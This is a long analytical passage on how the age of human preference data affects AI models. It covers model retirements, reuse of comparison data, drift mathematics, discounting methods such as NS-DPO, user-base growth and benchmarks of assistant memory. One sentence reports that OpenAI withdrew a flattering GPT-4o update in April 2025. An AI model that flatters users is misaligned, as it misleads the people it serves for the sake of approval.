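A model can stay in use after it is retired. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. That makes it possible to bring a model back, though so far the company has made only a limited exception, for Opus 3. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes how, after retiring the model in January 2026, the company kept it available to all paying users of its app and offered it to developers on request. People have therefore been able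 to use Opus 3 for longer than its official service life of 22 months. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

### One name, several models

A service life also doesn't show how long a model was used if the model changed while its name stayed the same. Since May 2026, OpenAI has offered developers the name "chat-latest", which always points to a recent ChatGPT model. After the first release on 5 May, the company changed the model behind the name on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. Software that uses this name has therefore received a new model every three to nine weeks without any change to its code. An earlier name of this kind, "chatgpt-4o-latest", lasted 18 months, from August 2024 to February 2026, but the models behind it may each have been used for much less time.

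OpenAI has also changed ChatGPT's style often. It released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. On 22 January 2026 it changed the standing instructions of the faster version, GPT-5.2 Instant, to make its default personality more conversational. On 10 February it updated the model again to make its answers "more measured and grounded in tone". In March it reduced the teaser-style phrases at the end of GPT-5.3 Instant's answers, and in May it made GPT-5.5 Instant's answers shorter, with fewer bullet points.

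These changes all concern style, so they involve the tastes that contractors' comparisons are meant to capture. A developer that adjusts style every few weeks has many chances to correct an outdated taste, but whether it does depends on what it bases the adjustments on. It can change a model's behaviour without collecting new comparisons, and the January change required no training.

Some versions last only days. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 and, in June 2025, a version of o4-mini that it had introduced less than a week earlier. The o4-mini update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automatic monitoring found that more of them were being flagged for their content.

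Fixed snapshots let developers keep using the same model even when OpenAI changes ChatGPT. For example, a product built on the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 could use that model for 40 months.

### Weights and products that stay in use

OpenAI can switch off GPT-5 because the model runs on computers the company controls. On 5 August 2025, two days before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI published the weights of two smaller models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone who has downloaded them can run them on their own machines for as long as they like, and OpenAI cannot retire those copies. The preferences OpenAI trained into them in 2025 will stay the same unless the person running them trains them further.

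Products that depend on a company's API can't outlive the model in this way, because their requests fail once the company shuts the model down. But they can keep a model in use long after most people have moved on. ChatGPT replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini in May 2025. In October 2026, Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) still warned website owners that their AI plug-ins might run on GPT-4o mini, which developers can use until January 2027. People who read a plug-in's text may not know which model wrote it. Batista notes that third-party tools can hide a model's name in a settings field, so even the website's owner may have to look for it.

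Customised versions can last longer than the model they came from. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some models, which means training them further on the customer's own examples. It shut down the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo in September 2024, but the versions that customers had fine-tuned from it kept running until October 2026, about 25 months longer. Some customers didn't want to give them up even then, and one wrote on a forum that people had spent disproportionate amounts of time adjusting these models to their needs.

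### Preferences that pass to the next model

Preference data has no fixed date after which developers must stop using it. A set of comparisons is stored as a file, so a developer can train a second model on it as easily as the first. A developer can also reuse a reward model to score answers from a language model that didn't exist when contractors made the comparisons.

There are good reasons to reuse old comparisons and old reward models. Collecting comparisons takes contractors' time, and many of the judgements in them will hardly have changed. But old comparisons also become less useful for reasons unrelated to changing preferences. They usually involve answers from weaker models, and a choice between two clumsy answers doesn't help much in telling apart two good ones. Similarly, an old reward model learned from answers that earlier models wrote, so its scores become less trustworthy as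 new models write differently.

The large AI companies publish little about the age of the comparisons used to train their models, so it is hard to know how much they reuse. The clearest dated example is the feedback users gave on GPT-4o in August 2025. OpenAI says this feedback shaped GPT-5.2, which stayed in ChatGPT until June 2026 and was still available to developers that July, eleven months after users gave the feedback. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

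Customers of AI companies have an even simpler reason to reuse their data. In December 2024, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune its models with DPO on their own comparisons. When OpenAI retires the underlying model, the customer loses the fine-tuned version but can keep the comparisons. The easiest way to rebuild the product is to train a newer model on them, which the customer can do without having to check whether anyone's preferences have changed.

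Preferences can also pass from one model to another without new comparisons. In October 2024, OpenAI introduced tools for distillation, in which a developer trains a small, cheap model on the answers of a larger one. If the larger model learned to write long, cautious answers because contractors liked them, the smaller model will tend to learn the same habit. The developer may never see the original comparisons or know when contractors made them.

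### Written guidelines

Companies also write down how their models should behave, and these documents stay in use from one model to the next. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 12 September, 27 October and 18 December 2025, and released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 during the same period.

Each revision left most of the document unchanged. The September version set out how far an AI agent may act without asking, and rewrote some passages in response to public comments that OpenAI had collected. In October the company added a section that advises the model against encouraging isolation or emotional dependence. The December revision added principles for users under 18 and otherwise made only minor edits. The text that carried over each time included passages that reflected opinions people had given months earlier.

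Guidelines can go out of date, as comparisons can, but outdated guidelines are easier to find and fix. The Model Spec is public and its revisions are dated. A reader who thinks a rule no longer matches what people want can point to the sentence, and OpenAI can rewrite it without collecting thousands of new judgements. OpenAI still has to get its models to follow the new wording, and the revision does not change fixed snapshots or downloaded copies.

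## Which time window matters

The defence's third premise is that the relevant period is the training run or the model's service life. For a user, the important measure is the age of the judgements behind an answer when the model gives it, and neither period measures that. Few people's preferences change much in a few months, which would support the defence if the training run were the relevant period, but nobody uses a model while it is training.

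### Preference age

Preference age is the time between when a preference is recorded and when a system acts on it. It has two parts, the time from recording to the system's release and the time from release to use.

The training run is part of the wait between collecting people's preferences and using the model, so it matters only because of the delay it adds. If a developer cuts a three-month run to one month and releases the model two months earlier, the preference data is two months newer on release day. Whether people change their minds during the run or just after it, later users get the outdated answer.

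Suppose a developer collects comparisons for three months, releases the model six months after collection ends and retires it fourteen months later. On the day it retires the model, the developer releases a successor that reuses the same comparisons and also stays in use for fourteen months.

| Moment | Months since collection began | Preference age |
|---|---|---|
| Collection ends | 3 | 0 to 3 months |
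| Release | 9 | 6 to 9 months |
| Retirement | 23 | 20 to 23 months |
| Successor's retirement | 37 | 34 to 37 months |

Both models are in service for 14 months, which is typical for recent models. By the end of that time, the preferences they were trained on are older than the service life by six to nine months for the first model and by 20 to 23 months for the second. Replacing models faster would not help much by itself. On this timeline, if a model spent only four months in an app, as GPT-5.1 did in ChatGPT, its preferences would be 10 to 13 months old when it left, and most of that time would have passed before its release. If its successor reused the comparisons, they would keep ageing.

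Company policies allow much older data. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) extended the time the company keeps chats from 30 days to five years for users who allow training on them. The five-year period also covers feedback that users submit about Claude's answers. According to heise online's *Opt-out required*, Anthropic justified the change by saying that development takes a long time, and that models released today began development 18 to 24 months ago. If Anthropic trained a model on feedback at the end of the five years, and the model followed the timeline above, the feedback would be more than six and a half years old when the model was retired. The policy permits this, but it does not show that Anthropic trains on feedback that old.

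### From a correlation to wrong choices

Panel studies report correlations. A developer would rather know how many choices an outdated model gets wrong, and how much those mistakes cost.

Take two answers, A and B. Let D₀ be how much more a person valued A than B when the developer recorded her preference, and D₁ how much more she values A than B now. Assume D₀ and D₁ are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation r. The system has the exact value of D₀ and picks A if it is positive and B if it is negative. That choice is wrong whenever D₀ and D₁ have opposite signs.

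Rescaling both differences to a standard deviation of 1 does not change their signs. The current difference is then

$$D_1 = r\,D_0 + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;E$$

where E is a standard normal variable independent of D₀. Now plot D₀ on the horizontal axis and E on the vertical axis. The cloud of points is round, so every direction from the centre is equally likely. The old preference favours A in the right half of the plane. The current preference also favours A in half of the plane, but the dividing line has turned by an angle θ whose cosine is r. The old and current preferences therefore disagree in two wedges, each of angle θ, out of a full circle of 2π:

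$$\text{share of choices reversed} = \frac{2\theta}{2\pi} = \frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

In *Number of Sign Changes*, Finch (2019) credits Rice with proving in 1945 that neighbouring values in a correlated normal series change sign at this same rate.

To find the cost, compare the system with a coin toss. A coin toss gives the person, on average, the midpoint between the two answers' values. Picking the better answer gains half the difference between them, and picking the worse one loses half. A system that knew her current preferences would always gain ½|D₁|. A system that follows the old ones gains ½D₁ when D₀ is positive and −½D₁ when D₀ is negative. In the equation for D₁, the part with E averages out to zero because it is unrelated to D₀. The average gain that remains is ½r|D₀|, and |D₀| has the same average as |D₁|. The system therefore gets a share r of the attainable gain, and

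$$\text{share of the gain lost} = 1 - r$$

The same share applies when a system picks the best of ten answers instead of two, provided the old and new values of the answers are jointly normal.

As an illustration, the table applies the stability curve from "What a measure of stability tells us" to the different windows, assuming a three-month training run. With measurement error removed, the correlation is 0.90 after one year and 0.82 after two. Relying on old preferences gives the wrong choice in 14% of cases after one year and loses 10% of the attainable gain. After two years, it gives the wrong choice in 19% of cases and loses 18% of the gain.

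| Window | Length | Choices reversed | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | 3 months | 7% | 3% |
| Service life | 14 months | 15% | 11% |
| Oldest preferences at retirement | 23 months | 19% | 17% |
| Oldest preferences at the successor's retirement | 37 months | 23% | 25% |

The expected loss over the training run alone is 3%. For the first model's oldest preferences, the loss grows to about six times that by the model's retirement and about nine times by its successor's retirement. The curve has round-number parameters and is not an estimate for AI answers, so the percentages could easily be half or double these. The ranking of the windows stays the same as long as preferences keep drifting.

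### What the formulas assume

The correlation r can describe one person's judgements of many pairs. Assuming a mean of zero is then harmless, because the choice of which answer in each pair to label A is arbitrary. Every kind of change in the person's preferences also lowers r. But hardly anyone has measured this correlation over a year or more.

The long panels instead measure the correlation across many people who answer one question. To use that correlation in the formula, we have to treat the question as a single pair of options that divides people evenly, and assume that no change affects everyone alike. Suppose everyone's preference moves by half a standard deviation in the same direction. The correlation across people stays at 1, so the formula gives no reversals, but 19% of people have changed sides. The formula would therefore give too low a figure for a topic such as same-sex marriage,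 where many people moved the same way. The assumption of an even split would make the figure much too high for a pair that nearly everyone judges alike, such as a correct answer and a garbled one.

The correlation must also be between strengths of preference, not yes-or-no answers. In the General Social Survey, yes-or-no answers on allowing abortion for any reason correlated at 0.63 over the first two years. Using that correlation, the formula predicts that 28% of people switched answers, but 18% did.

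Finally, the 14% figure assumes a bell curve. If a few large upheavals, such as a new job or a conversion, cause most of the change, then most of a person's choices will stay the same and a few strongly held ones will reverse. A correlation of 0.90 would then mean that fewer than 14% of choices reverse, but that those reversals matter more.

### Noise hides drift

A defender of the stationarity assumption can use the same curve to argue that drift adds little to the noise already in people's judgements. If two judgements of the same pair correlate at 0.60 when a person makes them one after the other, they disagree in 30% of cases. After two years, the correlation is 0.49 and they disagree in 34%, so drift has added only four percentage points. The 30% is realistic, since people in the small study of ChatGPT answers failed to repeat 32% of their choices after only three days.

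One reason is that a reward model combines thousands of judgements, which cancels most of the noise but leaves the drift. The table shows the share of the attainable gain that a system loses by following the average of several judgements, each with a reliability of 0.60.

| Judgements averaged | Gain lost, fresh judgements | Gain lost, two-year-old judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 36% |
| 10 | 3% | 21% |
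| 100 | Under 1% | 18% |

Most of the loss after two years comes from noise when there is only one judgement, but nearly all of it comes from drift when there are a hundred. The defender's point is therefore strongest for a system that has a few ratings from one user and weakest for a large developer with a well-trained reward model.

Noise also makes the problem hard to see in testing. A system with perfect knowledge of people's current preferences would match 78% of new single judgements, compared with 72% if it had perfect knowledge of their preferences from two years ago. A developer could attribute the six-point drop to harder prompts or a new group of contractors, even though the system was making the wrong choice in 19% of cases.

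The defender has a better reply, which is that reversals do little harm. If strong and weak preferences were equally likely to reverse, a reversal rate of 14% would lose 29% of the attainable gain, because each reversal would turn an average gain into an equal loss. The formula gives a loss of 10%, because a small change in taste can reverse a near-tie but not a strong preference, and a mistake about a near-tie loses little. The 14% of pairs that reverse account for only 5% of the total difference in value between the answers.

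There is some evidence that people change their answers more often on near-ties. Keswani and colleagues used each participant's other kidney decisions to estimate how close she was to indifference between the two patients in each repeated pair, and found that participants closer to indifference changed their answers more often. Their example also shows a limit of the reply, because the formula counts only the value to the person choosing, who can be nearly indifferent between two patients even when the decision matters enormously to both patients.

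The same study provides rare evidence of real people's answers moving away from a model trained on them. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each participant's answers from one session and tested it on the later sessions. For the 153 participants who were least consistent in both their answers and their apparent reasoning, the error rate rose with the number of comparisons since training. The rise was significant for three of the four sessions used for training. Constant noise would have produced the same error rate throughout, so these people's answers were changing in some way. Their moral views may have changed, but growing fatigue would also make later answers harder to predict. The sessions spanned two weeks at most, so they provide little evidence about changes over two years.

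### Old data or little data

If old judgements mislead a system, a developer could throw them away. The price is a smaller sample. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) expresses this as a sum of two errors. For a system that learns from the most recent n examples, the error is at most roughly

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{n}} + \text{largest drift within the last } n \text{ examples}$$

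where C depends on how complicated the thing to be learned is. The first term is statistical error, which shrinks as the window grows. The second can only grow.

Suppose one month of comparisons gives a statistical error of 8 points, and drift adds half a point for every month the window reaches back.

| Window | Statistical error | Drift error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
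| 4 months | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 16 months | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Four months is the best window here. If the developer collected only a sixteenth as many comparisons, every statistical error would be four times as large. The four-month window would then have a total error of 18 points and the sixteen-month window 16, and the best window would be about ten months. Preferences change at the same speed in both cases, so the best window depends on how much data the developer has as well as on how long preferences last.

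In practice, nobody knows the rate of drift in advance. The 2023 algorithm chooses a window from the data alone, and its guaranteed error is within a constant factor of what the best window would give. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) describes a similar procedure that starts with the latest example and keeps widening the window as long as the data pass a test.

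Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) proved in *Time and the Value of Data* that an infinite dataset from an earlier time can be worth no more than a finite amount of current data, because even a model that fits the old data perfectly will make errors about the present. On the illustrative curve, using two fresh judgements of each pair, at a reliability of 0.60, loses 13% of the attainable gain, while using any number of two-year-old judgements loses at least 18%. At a reliability of 0.25, the average that Bagaïni and colleagues found for risk-taking tasks, it takes seven fresh judgements to do better than an unlimited number of old ones.

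Valavi and colleagues also measured how fast real data lose value. They trained a version of the language model GPT-2 on Reddit posts from different periods and tested how well it predicted the next word in current posts. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of text were as useful as 50 megabytes of new text. The rate could be quite different for preferences, since this experiment measured changes in vocabulary and topics. Their mathematical result that larger datasets lose a greater share of their value should carry over to preferences more easily, because adding data to an already large dataset removes little noise.

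### Discounting old comparisons

A window treats a comparison as fully valid one day and worthless the next. Son and colleagues instead reduce the weight of comparisons gradually as they age. Their dynamic Bradley-Terry model is the usual formula with a reward that also depends on t, the time step at which someone made the comparison. They do not try to predict how the reward will change. The aim is to learn the reward at the current time step, T. Training uses all the comparisons, but it multiplies the penalty for misjudging a comparison from step t by

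$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$$

where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a value they used in several experiments, comparisons from the latest step count fully, those from 14 steps earlier count about half, and those from 50 steps earlier count about 8%. As γ approaches 1, the method turns into ordinary training. Applied to DPO, it is called non-stationary direct preference optimisation, or NS-DPO.

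Son and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly the method can do. They assume that scores depend linearly on d known features, that the data cover every time step and the relevant kinds of answer, and that the true preferences move no more than a total distance B over the whole record. The error again has two parts, a "learning" error from limited, noisy data and a "tracking" error from the movement of preferences. They set the discount at

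$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}}$$

so more drift calls for a steeper discount. The regret, which is how far the expected reward at time T falls short of the best achievable, is then at most of the order of

$$d\,B^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$$

for n comparisons, leaving out logarithmic factors. Sixteen times as many comparisons halve this limit. When preferences are stationary, standard methods need only four times as many to halve theirs.

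This is consistent with the point that more data cannot remove the error from drift, because B is the total drift over the record, and in this analysis a developer gets more comparisons by keeping a longer record. If B stays the same while the record grows, preferences must be changing more and more slowly. If they keep changing at a constant rate, B grows in proportion to n, so the limit rises with more data and guarantees nothing useful.

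### What the experiments show

Son and colleagues first used an artificial task in which preferences stayed fixed for 33 time steps, changed gradually over the next 33, and then stayed fixed again. NS-DPO judged more than 80% of new pairs correctly for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97, and ordinary DPO did clearly worse. Their formula for γ gives about 0.94 for this task, which is within that range. A sliding window that covered only the final stable period eventually did as well as NS-DPO but took longer to train, and wider windows did worse.

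They then trained Llama 2, a language model from Meta, on three kinds of data with known changes.

| Source of the comparisons | How the researchers made preferences change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers from several countries | Shifted gradually from American answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones | NS-DPO above 60% correct, DPO around 55% |
| UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and AI answers | Switched from one reward model's choices to another's | NS-DPO up to 20 points better |
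| A dataset of harmful and harmless requests | Changed the criterion from helpfulness to safety, suddenly or gradually | NS-DPO over 10 points better for gradual change |

Adding the date to each prompt, so that the model could learn how preferences depend on time, hardly helped. When there was no drift in the UltraFeedback data, NS-DPO did as well as DPO despite its discounting.

None of the drift was a change in a real person's preferences. The survey answers came from real people, but the drift was a switch from American to German respondents. In the other two datasets, reward models made the choices. The experiments show that the method can handle changing preferences, but not whether or how fast such changes occur. The everyday example in the plain-language summary by Son and colleagues is how good language models are at mathematics. The answer differs between 2020 and 2025 because the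 models improved, not because anyone's preferences changed.

The simulated changes were also very large. The 20-point advantage appeared when the two reward models disagreed on nearly all the comparisons and the switch came late in the record. When they disagreed on 70% or fewer of the UltraFeedback comparisons, the two methods performed about equally well. On the illustrative curve, 19% of choices reverse in two years. If real preferences change at a similar rate, ordinary training may perform almost as well even though it ignores the dates.

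A more basic limit is that discounting cannot make preferences more recent than the newest data. NS-DPO targets preferences at time T, when the record ends, but people use the model after that. In the worked timeline, even if the discount were so steep that only the last day of collection counted, the oldest preferences would be 20 months old when the model is retired, instead of 23. Discounting helps more when a developer combines comparisons from several years.

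### When discounting costs more than it saves

Real, dated preferences give a different result from the simulations. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren (2009) used more than 100 million film ratings that Netflix customers gave over six years. He trained two kinds of recommender system on each customer's earlier ratings, tried a range of exponential discounts on older ratings, and tested the predictions on later ones. Predictions improved as the discount weakened and were best with no discount.

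This happened even though Koren found that customers changed their tastes and their use of the star scale. Most customers had rated few films, so each old rating carried irreplaceable information. Old ratings also help with other people's recommendations. If many customers who liked one film also liked another, the link between the films can still hold after some of those customers' tastes have changed. Koren got better results by keeping every rating at full weight and modelling what had changed, such as a customer starting to give higher ratings, while treating the character of each film as fixed.

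The panel studies of attitudes also suggest that where people have settled dispositions, an answer from four years ago is as good a guide as one from two years ago. Ignoring the older answer would then double the variance of the noise without removing any drift error. With a reliability of 0.60, the loss of attainable gain would rise from 13% to 23%.

Discounting can also be wasteful when preferences have really changed, because they seldom all change together. Someone who used to like short answers and now wants detailed ones still wants them to be correct. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) tested this in *PEARL* with a system that chooses one of four stored AI answers for a user and learns from the score the user gave it, taken from the PRISM dataset. To simulate drift, they inverted some users' scores after the initial training, so that those users' favourite answers became their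 least favourite.

When half the users' preferences were inverted, random choice scored an average of 0.542 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best method with a sliding window scored only 0.560, and a similar method with no special way of forgetting scored 0.616. PEARL scored 0.641. It detects when its predictions for a user are worse than usual, then lowers its confidence only about the features of the answer it just misjudged and tries more alternatives there. Without drift, PEARL scored 0.681, about the same as a simple method that always picks the answer with the highest predicted score (0.684).

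In the same experiment, a model that never updated still beat random choice, by 0.604 to 0.548, when a quarter of users' preferences were inverted. With half inverted, it did no better than chance, and with three-quarters inverted it did worse, at 0.480 against 0.537. An inversion is far more extreme than any change in the panel studies, so these figures describe a worst case. Unlike a fixed snapshot, PEARL also continues to learn while people use it, so it keeps adding recently expressed preferences.

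The evidence favours discounting older data when changes in preferences are large, affect most comparisons and there is plenty of data from after them. Discounting is likely to do harm when data are scarce or when most of what people want has stayed the same. These latter conditions match what panel studies have found for most attitudes, and they match a single user's ratings particularly well.

A developer needs to know when each comparison was made to find out which description applies. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets available for analysis typically contain only the prompt, the candidate answers and a label for the preferred one. With dates, the developer can hold back the latest comparisons, train on the earlier ones with several discounts and see which discount best predicts the held-back comparisons. The gap between the two sets should match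 the time between collecting the training data and people using the model, which is 6 to 23 months for the model in the worked timeline.

A test without such a gap would probably favour too steep a discount on older comparisons. On the illustrative curve, the correlation with current preferences is 0.18 higher for the newest preferences than for those two years older. For a system that acts 20 months later, the difference shrinks to 0.12, because by then the temporary part of the newest preferences has faded too. Most of what still predicts people's choices is the lasting part, which the older comparisons also contain.

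## One user or a whole population

The defence's fourth premise is that the people a system serves have the same preferences as the people whose judgements it learned from. How time affects this premise depends on whether the target is the pooled preferences of many people or the preferences of one user.

One assistant can have both kinds of target. A company trains the model on a pooled target, and a memory of the user's earlier chats adjusts the answers. If the memory holds nothing useful, the user gets the default that suits the pool. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* similarly distinguishes standard reward models, which score answers to a prompt, from newer ones that also take in a summary of the individual user.

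### When people change and the pool does not

Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant, and 600 of them prefer short answers while 400 prefer long ones. Over the next year, 90 people in each group switch preferences.

| | Later prefer short | Later prefer long | Total at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first preferred short | 510 | 90 | 600 |
| At first preferred long | 90 | 310 | 400 |
| Total later | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

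The pool is still 60 to 40, so a developer who surveyed users again would find nothing to update. But if the assistant stored each person's preference at the start and never revised it, its settings are now wrong for 180 people.

Old personal settings can still be better than a fresh pooled default. An assistant that gives everyone short answers disappoints 400 people both before and after the switches, while the stored settings are wrong for 180. The stored settings would do worse only if more than 200 people in each group switched. New data would correct the 180 errors, which come from the passage of time, but a pooled default would still disappoint the 400 people who differ from the majority.

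### When the pool changes and people do not

Now suppose an assistant has 100 million users, 60% of whom prefer short answers. Another 700 million people join, and 45% of them prefer short answers. The combined share is

$$\frac{0.60 \times 100 + 0.45 \times 700}{800} = \frac{375}{800} = 46.9\%$$

Most users now prefer long answers, although nobody has changed their mind and every stored personal setting is still right. The share of users who prefer long answers rose by the newcomers' share of all users multiplied by the difference between the two groups, or 87.5% × 15 points = 13.1 points. Long answers would have become the majority preference after the first 200 million newcomers.

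The reversal does less damage than it seems to. A developer who kept short answers as the default would please 375 million people instead of 425 million, a loss of one user in 16. Either default leaves at least 375 million people with the length they like less. So for a pooled target, the fourth premise already fails on release day, mainly because people differ.

### Which statistic each target needs

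A single default for all users depends on the average preference of whoever is using the system, so the relevant evidence is how much that average changes over time. When a model is instead fitted to each user, we need to know how stable each person's own ranking of the options is.

Most panel studies report a test-retest correlation, which is a poor substitute for either the change in the average or the share of people who kept their preference. Among the 1,000 users, the correlation is 0.625, almost the same as the two-year figure for abortion attitudes in the General Social Survey. Readers could not tell from that figure that the average did not change, or that 82% of people kept their preference.

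The two targets also need different samples. A developer has to question the same people again to check personal settings. Doing so would miss the whole shift in the second example, since a panel of the first 100 million users would show no change on any measure. The developer needs a new sample of current users each time to check the pool.

### A user base that grew twelvefold

The preferences in the second example are invented, but the growth is close to what happened at OpenAI. Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 100 million in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) gives 1.2 billion, though this seems to be a total for the company, not just ChatGPT.

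If every user from 2023 had stayed, they would make up about a twelfth of users in September 2026. About a third would have joined since October 2025, a shorter period than the roughly 14 months a recent model stays in service. Generational replacement takes decades to change a country's population that much.

The newcomers also differ from the early users. Quartz, citing an OpenAI study, reported that about 80% of users had typically masculine first names when ChatGPT came out, but by June 2025 more than half had typically feminine ones. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found the fastest relative growth since July 2023 in Africa and Asia and in less developed countries. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English.

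None of this shows that newcomers want different answers. If people with feminine names preferred short answers ten percentage points more often than people with masculine names, a 30-point rise in their share of users would raise the overall preference for short answers by only three points. The switch to other languages may matter less than it seems, because the language is part of the prompt. A reward model can learn that Spanish speakers like a different style from English speakers if the developer has collected comparisons in Spanish. Differences that don't show up in the prompt are harder to handle. The most direct evidence that newcomers differ comes from Chatbot Arena, where people who started voting later were harsher from the start than earlier newcomers had been.

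User feedback may also be slow to reflect changes in the user base. OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they joined. If ratings come in proportion to messages, established users give more ratings per person than new ones.

### Changes in who labels the data

A pooled target can also move because the developer hires different people. If 60% of this year's contractors favour short answers and only 45% of next year's do, the reward switches from short answers to long ones even though users haven't changed. How often this happens is unknown, because there seems to be no published record of how the workforce that labels data for the large AI companies has changed.

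In Ouyang and colleagues' study, the reward models' accuracy was less than three percentage points lower when they predicted the preferences of contractors whose data they had not seen. This gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect, because the contractors all worked for the same company at about the same time. A later workforce in another country could differ more.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) provides a little more evidence on whether annotators' own preferences last. It surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks, 139 of whom reported jobs in data annotation or AI training. Participants rated everyday preferences, such as those for spicy food and competitive environments, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated these before and after.

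The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least a given amount. With a threshold of one point, 70% of the 470 events qualified. The share fell to 46% at two points, 17.5% at three and 7% at four.

Even the 17.5% is hard to interpret. Ratings also change when nothing has happened. Events that participants postponed or cancelled could have been used to measure how much, but the main estimate leaves them out. Nearly all the participants were under 40. The ratings concerned their own lives, so they provide little evidence of how the same people would judge AI answers.

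### Do assistants notice a change?

A personal target stays accurate only if the assistant detects when its user's preferences change. Researchers mostly test this with simulated users, because then they know exactly what changed and when.

*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses chat histories written for 20 invented people to test whether models can pick the reply that suits each person's current situation. One user loves pizza, then discovers a gluten allergy and later asks what to eat. The changes in *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) are less obvious. For example, a user who cycles to work says months later that they have broken a leg, but doesn't mention the bicycle.

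Li, Paranjape and colleagues generated six months of chat for each of 360 simulated users. A life event changes some of a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event but not the new preferences. One of the five possible replies suits the old preference. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents that carry out tasks for four simulated users modelled on characters from television comedies. The agents had to learn the users' preferences from their reactions, such as how much to explain or when to ask before acting. Each user changed five such preferences.

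| Test | What counts as correct | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Recognising the latest preference, from four replies | 25% by guessing | 43% on average, 59% for the best model |
| Chao and colleagues | Answering in line with the user's new circumstances | None given | 55.2% for the best existing model |
| Li, Paranjape and colleagues | Choosing the reply that suits the user now, from five | 20% by guessing | 52.8% for the best of 25 models |
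| Li, Chen and colleagues | Choosing the right setting both before and after a change | 11.2% with no memory | 25.4% with the best memory system |

Failure to notice change explains only part of these low scores. In Li, Paranjape and colleagues' test, the 25 models averaged 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones. When they were wrong, they picked the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were evenly spread. The models had trouble using a long history even when preferences stayed the same, and changes made them slightly less accurate. The researchers had also kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history, which explains how ten of the 25 could score below chance. The percentages therefore don't show how often an assistant errs in ordinary use.

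Newer models have not solved the problem. On 200 of the same questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and a version of Google's Gemini 4 scored 63.5%. Giving them only the relevant conversations did not help. When those conversations also included a sentence in which the user stated the new preference, the scores rose by 22 and 11 points, respectively, so the models' main difficulty was inferring the preference from the event.

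It is debatable how far assistants should infer a changed preference from a life event. In the opening example of *HorizonBench*, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct frameworks. Many real chief executives would still enjoy the discussion. Human annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, and a majority of them chose the intended answer on 87% of 60 questions. But they were picking the most likely of five options. In the survey of real people, fewer than one event in five came with large changes in several preferences. An assistant that rewrote its user's settings after every new job would often replace settings that were still right.

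Many of Chao and colleagues' scenarios involve a change of circumstances. Someone with a broken leg may like cycling as much as ever, but the assistant still has to stop recommending it. In indirect scenarios like this one, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered correctly 69% of the time when asked outright whether an old belief still held. When a request took the old situation for granted, such as one for a bicycle maintenance plan, the model objected to that assumption only 14% of the time.

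Dedicated memory systems often did no better, and most of those that Chao and colleagues tested scored below 10%. One reason is that a system can find an outdated entry without marking it for an update. When new information arrived, LightMem, the strongest of these systems, found the outdated entry among its closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. The researchers' own prototype, which checks whether old entries still hold as soon as new information arrives, scored 68.0%.

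Li, Chen and colleagues found a different fault in systems that search stored records for text resembling the current message. One user had objected to a reminder they hadn't requested. When the agent next had to decide whether to send a reminder, one system retrieved the earlier reminder but not the objection. The best memory in their test was a plain text file that the agent read in full. But when a user wanted different things at work and in private life, the agent still applied the preference from one context to the other 26.9% of the time. Agents that were told the current preference chose correctly both before and after the preference changed 98.3% of the time.

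### Every old statement or only the latest

In these simulations, a preference stays fixed until a definite change. The attitude surveys found that people's answers vary around a settled baseline. This variation makes a real change harder to recognise.

Suppose a user prefers short answers, and she asks for them in 80% of her remarks about length and for more detail in the other 20%. An assistant has 20 of her remarks on record and then receives five more. Her preference may be unchanged, or she may have come to prefer long answers just before the last five remarks and now ask for them 80% of the time. The table shows how often four simple rules give her the wrong setting in each case, assuming her remarks are independent.

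| Rule | Wrong if nothing has changed | Wrong after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the latest remark | 20% | 20% |
| Follow one stored remark, picked at random | 20% | 68% |
| Follow the majority of the last five | 6% | 6% |
| Follow the majority of all 25 | Under 1% | 98% |

An assistant that trusts only the user's latest remark would mistake inconsistency for a change of mind. Two consecutive remarks disagree 32% of the time even when the user's preference is settled, so the assistant would keep switching back and forth.

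Keeping every remark as a separate entry also fails. The memory then contains both "likes short answers" and "likes long answers", and the user gets whichever one the search finds. Counting all the remarks solves this for a user whose preferences are stable, but after a real change the count still gives the old preference until there are about as many new remarks as old ones.

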